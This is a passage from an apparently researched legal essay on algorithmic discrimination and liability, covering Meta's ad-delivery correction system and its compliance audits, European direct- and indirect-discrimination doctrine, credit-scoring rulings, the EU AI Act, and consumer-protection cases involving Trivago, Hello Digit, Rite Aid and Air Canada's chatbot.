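Meta calls the correction a Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. The benchmark for each group is its share of all the ads of any kind that Meta showed to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The system then measures the group's share of the impressions for this ad, where one impression is one showing to one person. For sex,

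variance = ½ × (|benchmark for men − actual share of men| + |benchmark for women − actual share of women|)

If men and women each make up half of the benchmark, and 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. That is roughly the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the benchmark. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

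When an ad drifts from the benchmark, the system changes the advertiser's bids. In a simplified version, a multiplier of 1.6 in auctions for women would raise the value of the timber company's ad from 1 cent to 1.6 cents, enough to beat the rival ad. The real system uses a machine-learning model instead of a fixed multiplier based on sex. The model receives the latest measurement for the ad and a numerical summary of the potential viewer, and predicts whether raising or lowering the bid would bring the audience closer to the benchmark. It doesn't receive the viewer's race or sex directly, so it is less like a separate cut-off for each group. But Meta does measure groups to change who sees which ads, and no court has ruled on whether that is lawful.

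The system can also close the gap by lowering the bids for men, which the settlement does not forbid. Fewer men then see the ad, but the number of women who see it does not increase.

### What the compliance reports measured

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023. For each four-month period, the targets set the percentage of housing ads that had to have a variance below 10% and the percentage that had to have a variance below 5%. The required percentages rose in stages. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results. The table shows figures from its first report and a later one for ads with at least 300 impressions.

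| Measure | First report: target | First report: result | Later report: target | Later report: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 73.4% | 86.7% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 57.6% |

Meta beat the targets for race by 3.6 to 6.1 points in these two reports, but by much less in another Guidehouse report. By then the 10% and 5% targets had reached their final levels of 80.1% and 56.8%, and Meta achieved 81.3% and 58.8%. Meta was therefore in full compliance even though about four in ten housing ads still had a racial variance above 5%.

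Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but not that the totals it supplied were right. Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, recalculated the results from those totals. It ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets. Because the targets count impressions rather than people, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score perfectly against an equal benchmark. The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it had. Using about 33,000 political ads from 2024 as a stand-in for housing ads, the researchers calculated that a platform could meet an 81% target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, which would exempt 79% of all impressions. They showed that the settlement would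 allow this but did not show that Meta does it.

### Audits since the settlement

Imana and colleagues then tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing so that the correction would apply. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the correction brought it below 5%. Sex showed little skew even without the correction. The researchers could not see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the corrected ads. This makes the corrected ads more likely to look close to the benchmark, but it can't explain the large gap between the corrected and uncorrected ads.

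Ads with the correction reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six pairs for the hair product, the number of viewers fell in both groups compared.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. The audience for the hair ad was 60% to 65% Black without correction and 43% to 44% Black when the researchers labelled it as housing. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the audience was still 55% to 60% Black. The test covered one product and only a few runs, but it suggests that the legal targets accounted for much of the reduction under the housing label.

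The newest audit, *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), examines Google search ads that a US state agency bought to tell people about help for small businesses. The agency ran two campaigns over 31 weeks in 2024, alike except that one told Google to maximise clicks and the other to maximise useful visits to the agency's website. Among users whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55% of the impressions in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. Men clicked more often, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the site. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of the difference, but a plausible one is the campaign goal, a configuration setting that the agency's contractor picked from a menu and that makes no reference to sex.

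The agency then tried setting separate budgets for men and women. In the campaign for clicks, this reduced the male share of impressions from 55% to 52.2%, though at a higher cost. A cheaper version that also reached people whose sex Google didn't know left the male share at 54.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. US advertisers could not use this method to correct learned skew in housing, job or credit ads, because the platforms have removed demographic targeting for those ads.

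### College ads in the District of Columbia

In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta over ad delivery alone. It alleged that Meta's algorithm disproportionately steered for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. The suit relies on the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act and its consumer-protection statute.

In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* of 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss any of the claims against Meta. She accepted that personalised advertising is a service Meta provides to users, so a user who gets a worse selection because of race has been denied equal service. On disparate impact, she found that the complaint identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and linked it to a disparity. The plaintiff did not have to say which input or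 weight caused the disparity. She also let the consumer-protection claims proceed, because Meta had allegedly told users that it chose ads for relevance but had not disclosed that race played a part.

Williams's ruling on Section 230 goes further than *Roommates.com*, where the site had helped write the allegedly unlawful statements. The college ads were lawful and Meta had written none of them, but Williams held that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering of the ads, not from their content. It didn't matter that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the ads.

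Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the order as upholding claims of both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The order did uphold both, but it contains little about intent. Williams quoted the allegation that Meta acts wholly or partly because of users' race "or proxies" for it, and found it sufficient at this stage. She didn't ask whether anyone at Meta wanted the result, or whether a learned proxy would count if race itself was not an input. She also didn't address Meta's likely justification, that people see the ads they are most likely to click. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing.

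### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

In 2025, two European equality bodies reached conclusions about Meta's ad delivery without asking what Meta intended. Both cases began with experiments in which the campaign group Global Witness placed job ads on Facebook and recorded who saw them. In the Dutch case, the algorithm showed women ads for "typically female professions", according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*.

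The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly by sex, meaning through a neutral practice that disadvantages one group without justification (decision 2025-17, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute held that Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it to stop it from reinforcing stereotypes. On that view, a company is at fault if it fails to notice a pattern its algorithm has learned.

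France's Defender of Rights reached the same legal conclusion on 10 October and gave Meta three months to address the problem, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the ruling in November, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body's decision is legally binding, so a claimant who wants an enforceable order or damages would have to go to court.

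### When "the algorithm is neutral" works

Companies use the word "neutral" to make at least two arguments. One is that the software treats all content alike, so the company did not help to create anything unlawful. This argument succeeded in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which victims of Hamas attacks and their families sued over algorithms that had suggested Hamas's posts to users. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 applied because Facebook matched posts to people in the same way whatever the posts contained. The argument is strong when the harm lies in the content, but weak when the complaint is that the company showed lawful ads to some people and withheld them from others.

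The platforms' other argument is that their software doesn't treat people differently by race or sex. A platform can't argue this about a targeting menu with a box for each sex. It may be able to argue it about delivery if the model has no data on the trait, and that could decide the case under a law that requires intent. The argument makes little difference where unjustified effects are enough to show discrimination, as they were for the Dutch and French bodies.

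| Case | Mechanism | Did the authority treat it as intentional? | What happened to the neutrality argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roommates.com* | Required questions, text box | Did not decide | Failed for the questions, worked for the text box |
| *Liapes* | Mainly age and sex menus | Yes, if the allegations are true | Worked at trial level, failed on appeal |
| *United States v. Meta* | Menus, lookalike tool, delivery | The department alleged that it was | Untested, because Meta settled |
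| *Equal Rights Center* | Delivery | Let the claim proceed, with little analysis | Failed at the first stage |
| Dutch and French rulings | Delivery | No, indirect discrimination | Failed |

The federal part of this enforcement may not last. The settlement's targets bind Meta only while it is in force, and its term was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court. HUD has since moved to drop its disparate-impact regulation. A new federal case over delivery would therefore probably have to rest on the allegation that Meta's models use sex or race as data, and the only proof of that is inside the company.

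## Legal systems where direct discrimination needs no intent

The Dutch and French rulings on Meta's job ads concerned indirect discrimination, which a company can justify if its practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. European law is stricter about direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably "on grounds of" a protected trait. A company generally can't justify direct discrimination with a business need. The exceptions are narrow, such as a job that genuinely requires a woman, although employers may also try to justify direct age discrimination.

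In EU law, a claimant alleging direct discrimination doesn't have to prove a discriminatory purpose. Direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing and so covers more cases than disparate treatment, according to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023). UK law developed alongside EU law and takes the same approach. Lord Walker, then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in 2011 that direct discrimination needs no guilty mind and may be "just something that has got into the system". He was writing about institutions run by people, but the phrase also fits a learned proxy.

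The contrast with the United States is smaller for hard-coded rules. Kelly-Lyth (2025) notes in *Algorithmic discrimination* that disparate treatment can also rest on an explicit classification, as it did in *Manhart*. The two systems differ more over criteria that don't mention a protected trait. An American court asks why someone chose or kept such a criterion, while a European court asks whether the trait was the ground of the decision. A court can at least apply the European test to a model that nobody steered.

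### A swimming pool and an electricity meter

In 1985 a retired couple, both aged 61, went to a council swimming pool in Eastleigh, in southern England. The wife got in free and the husband, Peter James, paid 75p. The council gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. It wanted to help people living on pensions.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held by three to two that this was direct sex discrimination. James would have got in free but for his sex, and the council's good motive made no difference. The U.S. Supreme Court, by contrast, accepted that Kentucky's pension formula depended on pension status, not age.

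*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that British judges have since treated *James* as a case of "exact correspondence" between a criterion and a trait. For the correspondence to be exact, everyone the rule disadvantaged had to be a man. It didn't have to disadvantage all men, and it didn't affect those under 60 or over 64.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the criterion matched the protected characteristic much less closely. CHEZ, an electricity company, put meters on pylons six to seven metres up in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, but at 1.7 metres in other districts. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, couldn't read her meter and believed that CHEZ was overcharging her. CHEZ said it had placed the meters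 high to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

The EU's highest court held that Nikolova's claim could succeed even though she and some of the district's residents were not Roma. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had "introduced and/or maintained" it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The judges left that finding to the Bulgarian court but told it to consider that CHEZ used the practice only in districts known to be mainly Roma, that it had blamed Roma for most of the tampering in other cases, and that it had offered no evidence of tampering because it considered the problem common knowledge. If such facts raised a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity.

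"Maintained" here, like "reaffirmed" in *Feeney*, covers a decision to keep a practice. But *Feeney* requires that the decision maker wanted the harm to the group, while CHEZ could lose for relying on a stereotype about who steals, even if it sincerely wanted to stop theft.

### A test that nobody could explain

Indirect discrimination does not require the reason for a decision to be connected with the trait. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), British civil servants had to pass a skills test to become eligible for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and older candidates also did much worse than younger ones, but nobody knew why. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to show the reason for the disparity, but the UK Supreme Court held that they had to show only that the test caused it.

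The ruling in *Essop* suits machine learning well because the claimants did not have to explain why the test disadvantaged their group. A claimant can likewise establish a model's unequal effect from its results, without finding the proxy inside it. She must still have suffered the same disadvantage as her group. The employer can answer that she failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up, and can also try to justify the test.

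### The case for calling a learned proxy direct discrimination

Most European scholars had assumed that discrimination by algorithms would nearly always be indirect. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) called a narrow focus on indirect discrimination "legally flawed". Its argument builds on a distinction the UK Supreme Court drew in a 2009 case about a Jewish school's admissions policy. The ground of a decision can be inherently racial, because of the criterion used, or subjectively racial, because of what influenced the person deciding.

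In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) gives the example of a model that lowers an applicant's score for having attended a girls' school. If a recruiter followed a paper checklist that deducted five points for the same thing, the employer would be liable for direct discrimination whatever the recruiter was thinking. She sees no reason for a different result when software makes the deduction. On this view, Amazon's experimental recruiting models directly discriminated when they marked down graduates of two women's colleges, even though no one at Amazon had asked for the markdown.

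The subjective route is more ambitious. British courts already treat a manager's unconscious bias as direct discrimination. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that if recruiters favoured men for years and a model learned from their decisions, the model has automated that bias and the law should treat it as direct discrimination too. Active verbs or certain sports could then count as discriminatory criteria because of how the model learned to select for them, even though many women also use active verbs.

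That makes the history of the training data decisive, but that history can be hard to interpret. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that favours slow speech because slow speakers sell more. If they sell more because clients prefer men, and men in this workforce speak more slowly, the model is predicting sales partly by predicting sex. The EU's highest court has held that an employer can't use customers' prejudices to justify discrimination, but an employer may be unable to tell which of its sales depended on those prejudices.

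### How close the fit must be

The British test requires a closer fit than the Ninth Circuit's footnote in *Pac. Shores*. The tutoring company's school-leaving rule, with its 95% fit, might satisfy the footnote, but it would fail the British test because it also turned away 10 younger applicants.

EU judges have been less exact. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a workplace ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. Weerts and colleagues point out that the narrower ban would also affect someone wearing a big political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion. The same court was strict in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a Danish car lender asked for extra proof of identity from a borrower born outside the EU and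 the European Free Trade Association. It held that country of birth alone does not reveal someone's ethnic origin. No one has set a percentage of overlap that separates these cases.

Weerts and colleagues suggest that in the decided cases the proxy has a deterministic link to the protected characteristic. For example, a woman would not be pregnant but for her sex. A merely statistical link would support only a claim of indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues also require that the proxy significantly influenced the result.

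In a test for proxies for sex in a standard dataset of 48,842 Americans, the highest-scoring variable was a person's relationship to the head of the household. It scored only 0.271 on a measure that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Yet almost everyone listed as "husband" was male and almost everyone listed as "wife" was female, so an auditor who looked only at the overall score could miss two nearly perfect proxies.

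Several variables can also form an exact proxy together. If a boys' school began admitting girls, having attended it would no longer identify someone as a man, but having attended it and being over a certain age would. Machine learning is good at finding such combinations, and courts have yet to decide how complicated a combination they will accept as an exact proxy.

Another objection is that a statistical proxy is not a ground for a decision. In *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Campbell and Smith (2022) propose that someone discriminates directly by treating a person adversely and regarding that person's trait as a factor in favour of doing so. A lender that has never heard of its model's proxy does not regard anyone's ethnicity as a factor, and it would be odd to attribute that attitude to a weight of 0.06. The objection is serious for the subjective route,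 which depends on an analogy between a training procedure and a biased mind. It is harder to reconcile with *James*, where the council had no view about men at all.

Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, thinks the doctrine could cover learned proxies that people can detect and understand. A CV screener built on a large language model may use proxies that stay hidden, and its answers can vary between runs. For such a system, she suggests that an applicant might rely on *CHEZ* to show that a protected trait "determined" the decision without identifying the exact proxy.

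### The postcode model under these tests

Suppose groups A and B in the postcode example differ by ethnicity. The postcode and debt models each rejected 800 people from B and 200 from A.

| Question | Postcode model | Debt model |
|---|---|---|
| Does everyone rejected belong to B? | No, 80% do | No, 80% do |
| Would a rejected member of B escape the criterion but for her ethnicity? | Not certain, since 20% of A live there | Not certain, since 20% of A have heavy debts |
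| Does the criterion predict default only because of ethnicity? | Yes | No |
| Is B at a particular disadvantage? | Yes | Yes |

Under the exact-correspondence test, both models amount to indirect discrimination at most. The approach in *Jyske Finans* probably leads to the same result, because a postcode is a weaker indicator of ethnicity than a country of birth usually is. The subjective route also does little to establish direct discrimination, because the model learned from borrowers' actual defaults rather than from a prejudiced loan officer's decisions.

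The claimant has a better argument under *CHEZ*, because the test there is the reason for the treatment, and a claim can succeed even if the district is mixed. The lender would have to prove that its criterion rested on factors unrelated to ethnicity, but an audit would show the opposite. A lender that kept the model after seeing the audit would be "maintaining" it with that knowledge. The 200 rejected members of A might also sue, as Nikolova did.

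The lender would reply that CHEZ's managers apparently believed something about Roma, whereas its own managers believed only that the model was accurate. That reply could succeed, because the court in CHEZ was writing about human reasons. But if a court did find that ethnicity was the ground for the lender's decisions, the model's accuracy would not be a defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's highest court ruled out sex-based insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

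If the postcode model discriminates only indirectly, the lender can try to justify it. Predicting default is a legitimate aim, so some scholars fear that courts will nearly always accept an accurate model. Kelly-Lyth answers, much like the mock *Zootopia* opinion, that courts could require a company to explain why a feature is appropriate. The company must also use the least discriminatory means reasonably available.

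### Rulings on rankings and risk scores

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal dealt with a lender, Svea Ekonomi, that openly used protected traits. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company refused a man credit for an online purchase in July 2015. It scored him statistically by sex, age, language and place of residence, without assessing his own finances. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

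On 21 March 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice, backed by a conditional fine of €100,000. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that it found direct discrimination on several grounds at once. The case is strong authority against putting a trait into a score, however well the statistics support doing so, but much weaker authority on proxies that a model learns by itself.

The Dutch tax authority used a learned risk model to select childcare-benefit applications for closer checks. Officials included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, and the model learned in training how much weight to give it. The government resigned in January 2021 over the wider scandal, in which the authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The Dutch data-protection regulator found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later in 2021 fined the authority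 €2.75 million for this and related violations.

The regulator applied data-protection law and so avoided a difficulty under the EU's race directive, which excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A claimant relying on the directive would have had to connect nationality with ethnic origin. In the United States, *Espinoza* similarly separates citizenship from national origin.

When software uses a trait openly, the claimant needn't show exact correspondence. *Identifying direct discrimination in “proxy cases”*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, explains that in a 2017 case on hostels for released prisoners, the UK Supreme Court limited the exact correspondence requirement to proxies. There were six hostels for women and 94 for men, so women were more likely to be placed far from home. The court held that this was direct discrimination even though some women got a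 place nearby.

On 31 December 2020, the Bologna labour court ruled on a ranking that used no protected trait. Deliveroo, a food-delivery company, scored its riders on reliability and on how often they worked at busy times, and riders with better scores could book shifts earlier. Riders who cancelled late lost points whatever the reason, including illness or a strike. The court found indirect discrimination, chiefly against riders who took part in union action, and awarded €50,000 to the unions that sued.

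*Counterfactual fairness*, a study of the case, describes how Deliveroo waived the penalty after an accident at work or a platform failure, although the company argued that the ranking treated everyone alike. Deliveroo could therefore consider reasons for absence when it wanted to, and the court treated the ranking's failure to account for other reasons as deliberate. Liability didn't require intent, but the exceptions made the design hard to defend.

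None of these rulings depended on a proxy that appeared only in training. Face recognition errors may be a clearer test. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) mention a Black courier who lost access to his work account because an identity check didn't recognise his face. They criticise a draft reform of Germany's main equality statute for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. Kelly-Lyth considers existing European law fairly robust, but concedes that current interpretations of direct discrimination don't seem to cover a system that works badly for people missing from its training data.

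### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates the probability that someone will repay and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

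The EU's highest court rejected that division of labour between credit bureau and lender in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The court held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because the bureau would say it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked.

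Carmen Arroyo faced much the same gap in Connecticut, where the Second Circuit held that CoreLogic had not caused the landlord's refusal. The American court looked for the last independent choice between the vendor and the harm, while the European court considered how much that choice contributed to the outcome. The products also differed, because SCHUFA set the weights in its score, whereas CoreLogic's filter ran on the landlord's settings. SCHUFA therefore resembles SafeRent or Workday more than CoreLogic.

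*SCHUFA* gives the borrower rights against the credit bureau, including human review and information about the logic of the decision, but it doesn't make the bureau liable for discrimination. Liability for discrimination usually falls on the company that refused her, and Kelly-Lyth argues that an employer should be liable whether it built or bought its software. EU directives provide that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination", without requiring that a person did the discriminating.

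In February 2025, the same court explained the right to information in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which arose after a mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a formula alone is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

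A borrower in postcode 1 would learn from such an explanation that she would have got the loan in postcode 2. She would not learn that postcode was a proxy for ethnicity, because a borrower rejected by the debt model would get an explanation of the same form. She could still use it to begin a claim. In *CHEZ*, the court warned that a company's refusal to disclose information must not defeat the purpose of equality law. That warning is a more promising starting point than the data rulings in the Workday case.

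### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but it does not create a new claim for discrimination. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and keep technical documentation that equality bodies can request. Public bodies that deploy these systems, and companies that use them for credit scoring, must first assess the risks to fundamental rights. A person affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision.

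These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The main rules for these uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission has also given EU-funded AI researchers a method for assessing risks to rights. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and doesn't average across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*), so a low risk to privacy can't offset a high risk of discrimination.

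Auditors need data on ethnicity to look for learned proxies, but the GDPR tightly restricts such data. The AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process it, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends the legal basis for this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and this change could help auditors.

The Act might also widen the list of protected grounds. Parviainen argues that once an EU regulation governs recruitment software, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights could apply to it. The Charter's ban on discrimination has an open list of grounds that includes social origin, property and birth. Some variables that now count as proxies could then be protected grounds, so the claimant would not have to prove a link with ethnicity or sex.

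A claimant seeking compensation will still depend mainly on national equality and data-protection law, because the EU's new product liability directive doesn't treat discrimination by itself as compensable damage. A developer's failure to check its data for bias could help her raise a presumption of discrimination, but the AI Act doesn't require this failure to have that effect.

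## Consumer protection, where intent is usually beside the point

In Europe or the United States, a woman who sues over a biased credit model has to link the denial of credit to a protected trait. Consumer-protection law doesn't require that link, and the company's purpose seldom matters. The main U.S. federal provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce.

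### Deception, unfairness and knowledge

The definitions of deceptive and unfair practices don't refer to what the company wanted or knew. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) defined a practice as deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer does. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

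Knowledge matters mainly when the FTC wants money. The table is based on an overview of the agency's powers by the FTC (2025).

| What the FTC seeks | What it must show about the company's knowledge |
|---|---|
| A court order to stop the practice | Nothing |
| Refunds after the agency has ruled against the company | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
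| Refunds for breaking a specific FTC trade rule | Nothing |
| Penalties for breaking such a rule | Actual knowledge that the rule prohibited the practice, or circumstances that implied it |
| Penalties for repeating a practice the FTC has already condemned at another company | Actual knowledge that the practice was unlawful |

A company often doesn't know that its model has learned a harmful error. A court can still order the company to stop, so the argument is then about what the company could have found out. Customers can hardly avoid an error if they don't know a model is judging them. The company will also struggle to show that the benefits outweighed the injury if a cheap test would have prevented most of the injury and kept the benefits. The FTC can therefore treat the failure to test as part of the unfair practice.

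### Trivago's best prices

Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, told Australian television viewers that it made it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, it displayed one offer in large green type. The Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020) explains how an algorithm chose that offer. Booking sites paid Trivago for every click, and the algorithm gave each offer a score based on the room price, the payment per click and other inputs. One of those inputs was an estimate of Trivago's revenue from showing the offer:

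gain = predicted chance of a click × adjusted payment per click

Suppose one site offers a room for $200, pays Trivago $1 per click and has a 5% chance of getting a click. Trivago's expected gain is 5 cents. Another site charges $210 for the same room, pays $2 per click and has a 4% chance, so Trivago's expected gain is 8 cents. A lower price still helped an offer's score, but the more expensive offer could win the green spot. Trivago also removed offers whose payment fell below a minimum, even if they were the cheapest.

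The expert witnesses agreed that the algorithm had placed a more expensive offer above a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. They disagreed about how much the payment per click affected the ranking. The consumer regulator's expert, Victor Bajanov, trained a machine-learning model to predict which offer came top. He attributed 53–59% of the result to the payment and no more than 1% to the room price. Trivago's expert, the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, adjusted the inputs to the real algorithm and attributed 34–45% to the payment and 46–60% to the price.

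The trial judge didn't choose between them, because they had answered different questions and the payment was very significant on either account. Both could be right. If competing sites charge nearly the same for a room, price could rarely decide the winner even though it has a large effect when it varies.

The ranking was of some use to customers, since the top offer cost less than the average offer in about 85% of listings. Trivago's legal problem was that it presented these offers as the best ones available. It could probably have used much the same algorithm if it had clearly told customers about the payments.

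In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the judge set the penalty at A$44.7 million. Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million, and the regulator at least A$90 million. Customers had clicked about 57 million times on top offers that weren't the cheapest, and the parties estimated that these customers had overpaid by roughly A$30 million. The judge found that Trivago had designed the algorithm intentionally "in the sense of not accidental", but he didn't decide what its managers had been thinking and doubted that the evidence would have allowed him to. Deliberateness can increase a penalty in Australia, but the regulator didn't need to prove it to establish liability.

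### Hello Digit's guarantee

Hello Digit's app examined a customer's checking account, estimated how much the customer could spare and moved that amount into savings. The company charged $5 a month and promised that the app "never transfers more than you can afford". It also offered a "no overdraft guarantee" and said it would reimburse customers for any overdraft.

The CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* describes an August 2022 order against the company for deception. The app routinely caused overdrafts, and the company sometimes refused to reimburse the fees. According to the CFPB, the company received complaints about overdrafts every day and had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017. Hello Digit also kept interest on customers' savings after saying it wouldn't. It had to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers.

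The CFPB called the algorithm faulty, but even a good one could have broken this guarantee. Suppose 99.9% of transfers are safe and the app makes 100 transfers a year for each customer. The chance that a customer has at least one overdraft in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or nearly one in ten. Further training might reduce that figure but is unlikely to bring it to zero. The company could have left more money in each account, reimbursed everyone or dropped the word "never". It made no legal difference whether a programmer had written the formula for the transfers or a model had learned it, because the company had written the promise itself.

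### Rite Aid's face recognition

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, made no promises about its face recognition system because it didn't tell customers it had one. The FTC (2023) therefore alleged unfairness. Cameras compared shoppers' faces with photographs of people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. When the software found a match, staff received an alert on their phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

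Rite Aid had bought the software from two vendors. One stated in its contract that it made no promises about accuracy, and the other warned in its alerts that a match was only "PROBABLE". Rite Aid didn't ask either vendor for test results, and it ran a pilot without measuring how often the software was wrong. An internal presentation recommending expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

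Good test results from a vendor might not have been enough, because the number of false alerts also depends on how a store uses the software. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. A store that compares 1,000 visitors a day with 20,000 photographs makes 20 million comparisons and gets about 20 false alerts a day. If it uses only 200 photographs of local suspects, it gets about one false alert every five days.

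Rite Aid had enrolled at least tens of thousands of people, many from blurry or badly lit images. Stores received alerts about people enrolled on the other side of the country. An image uploaded in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Rite Aid and its vendors had set the minimum confidence score for an alert, but employees generally couldn't see the score. Employees also didn't record an outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, so the company couldn't calculate an error rate.

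Rite Aid staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false facial recognition match. At another store, staff called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC alleged that alerts in mainly Black and Asian areas were more likely to have low confidence scores, and that Rite Aid had never checked whether errors varied by race or sex. It presented this disparity as part of the injury to consumers and didn't need to show that anyone at Rite Aid had intended it. The agency has since given up disparate-impact claims and might omit the disparity today, but a false accusation harms a shopper of any race.

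The case settled, so no court tested the allegations. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, as reported in Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. The FTC didn't sue the vendors. Their disclaimers strengthened the case against Rite Aid, since both vendors had warned that matches could be wrong.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week, but didn't get the refund.

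In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

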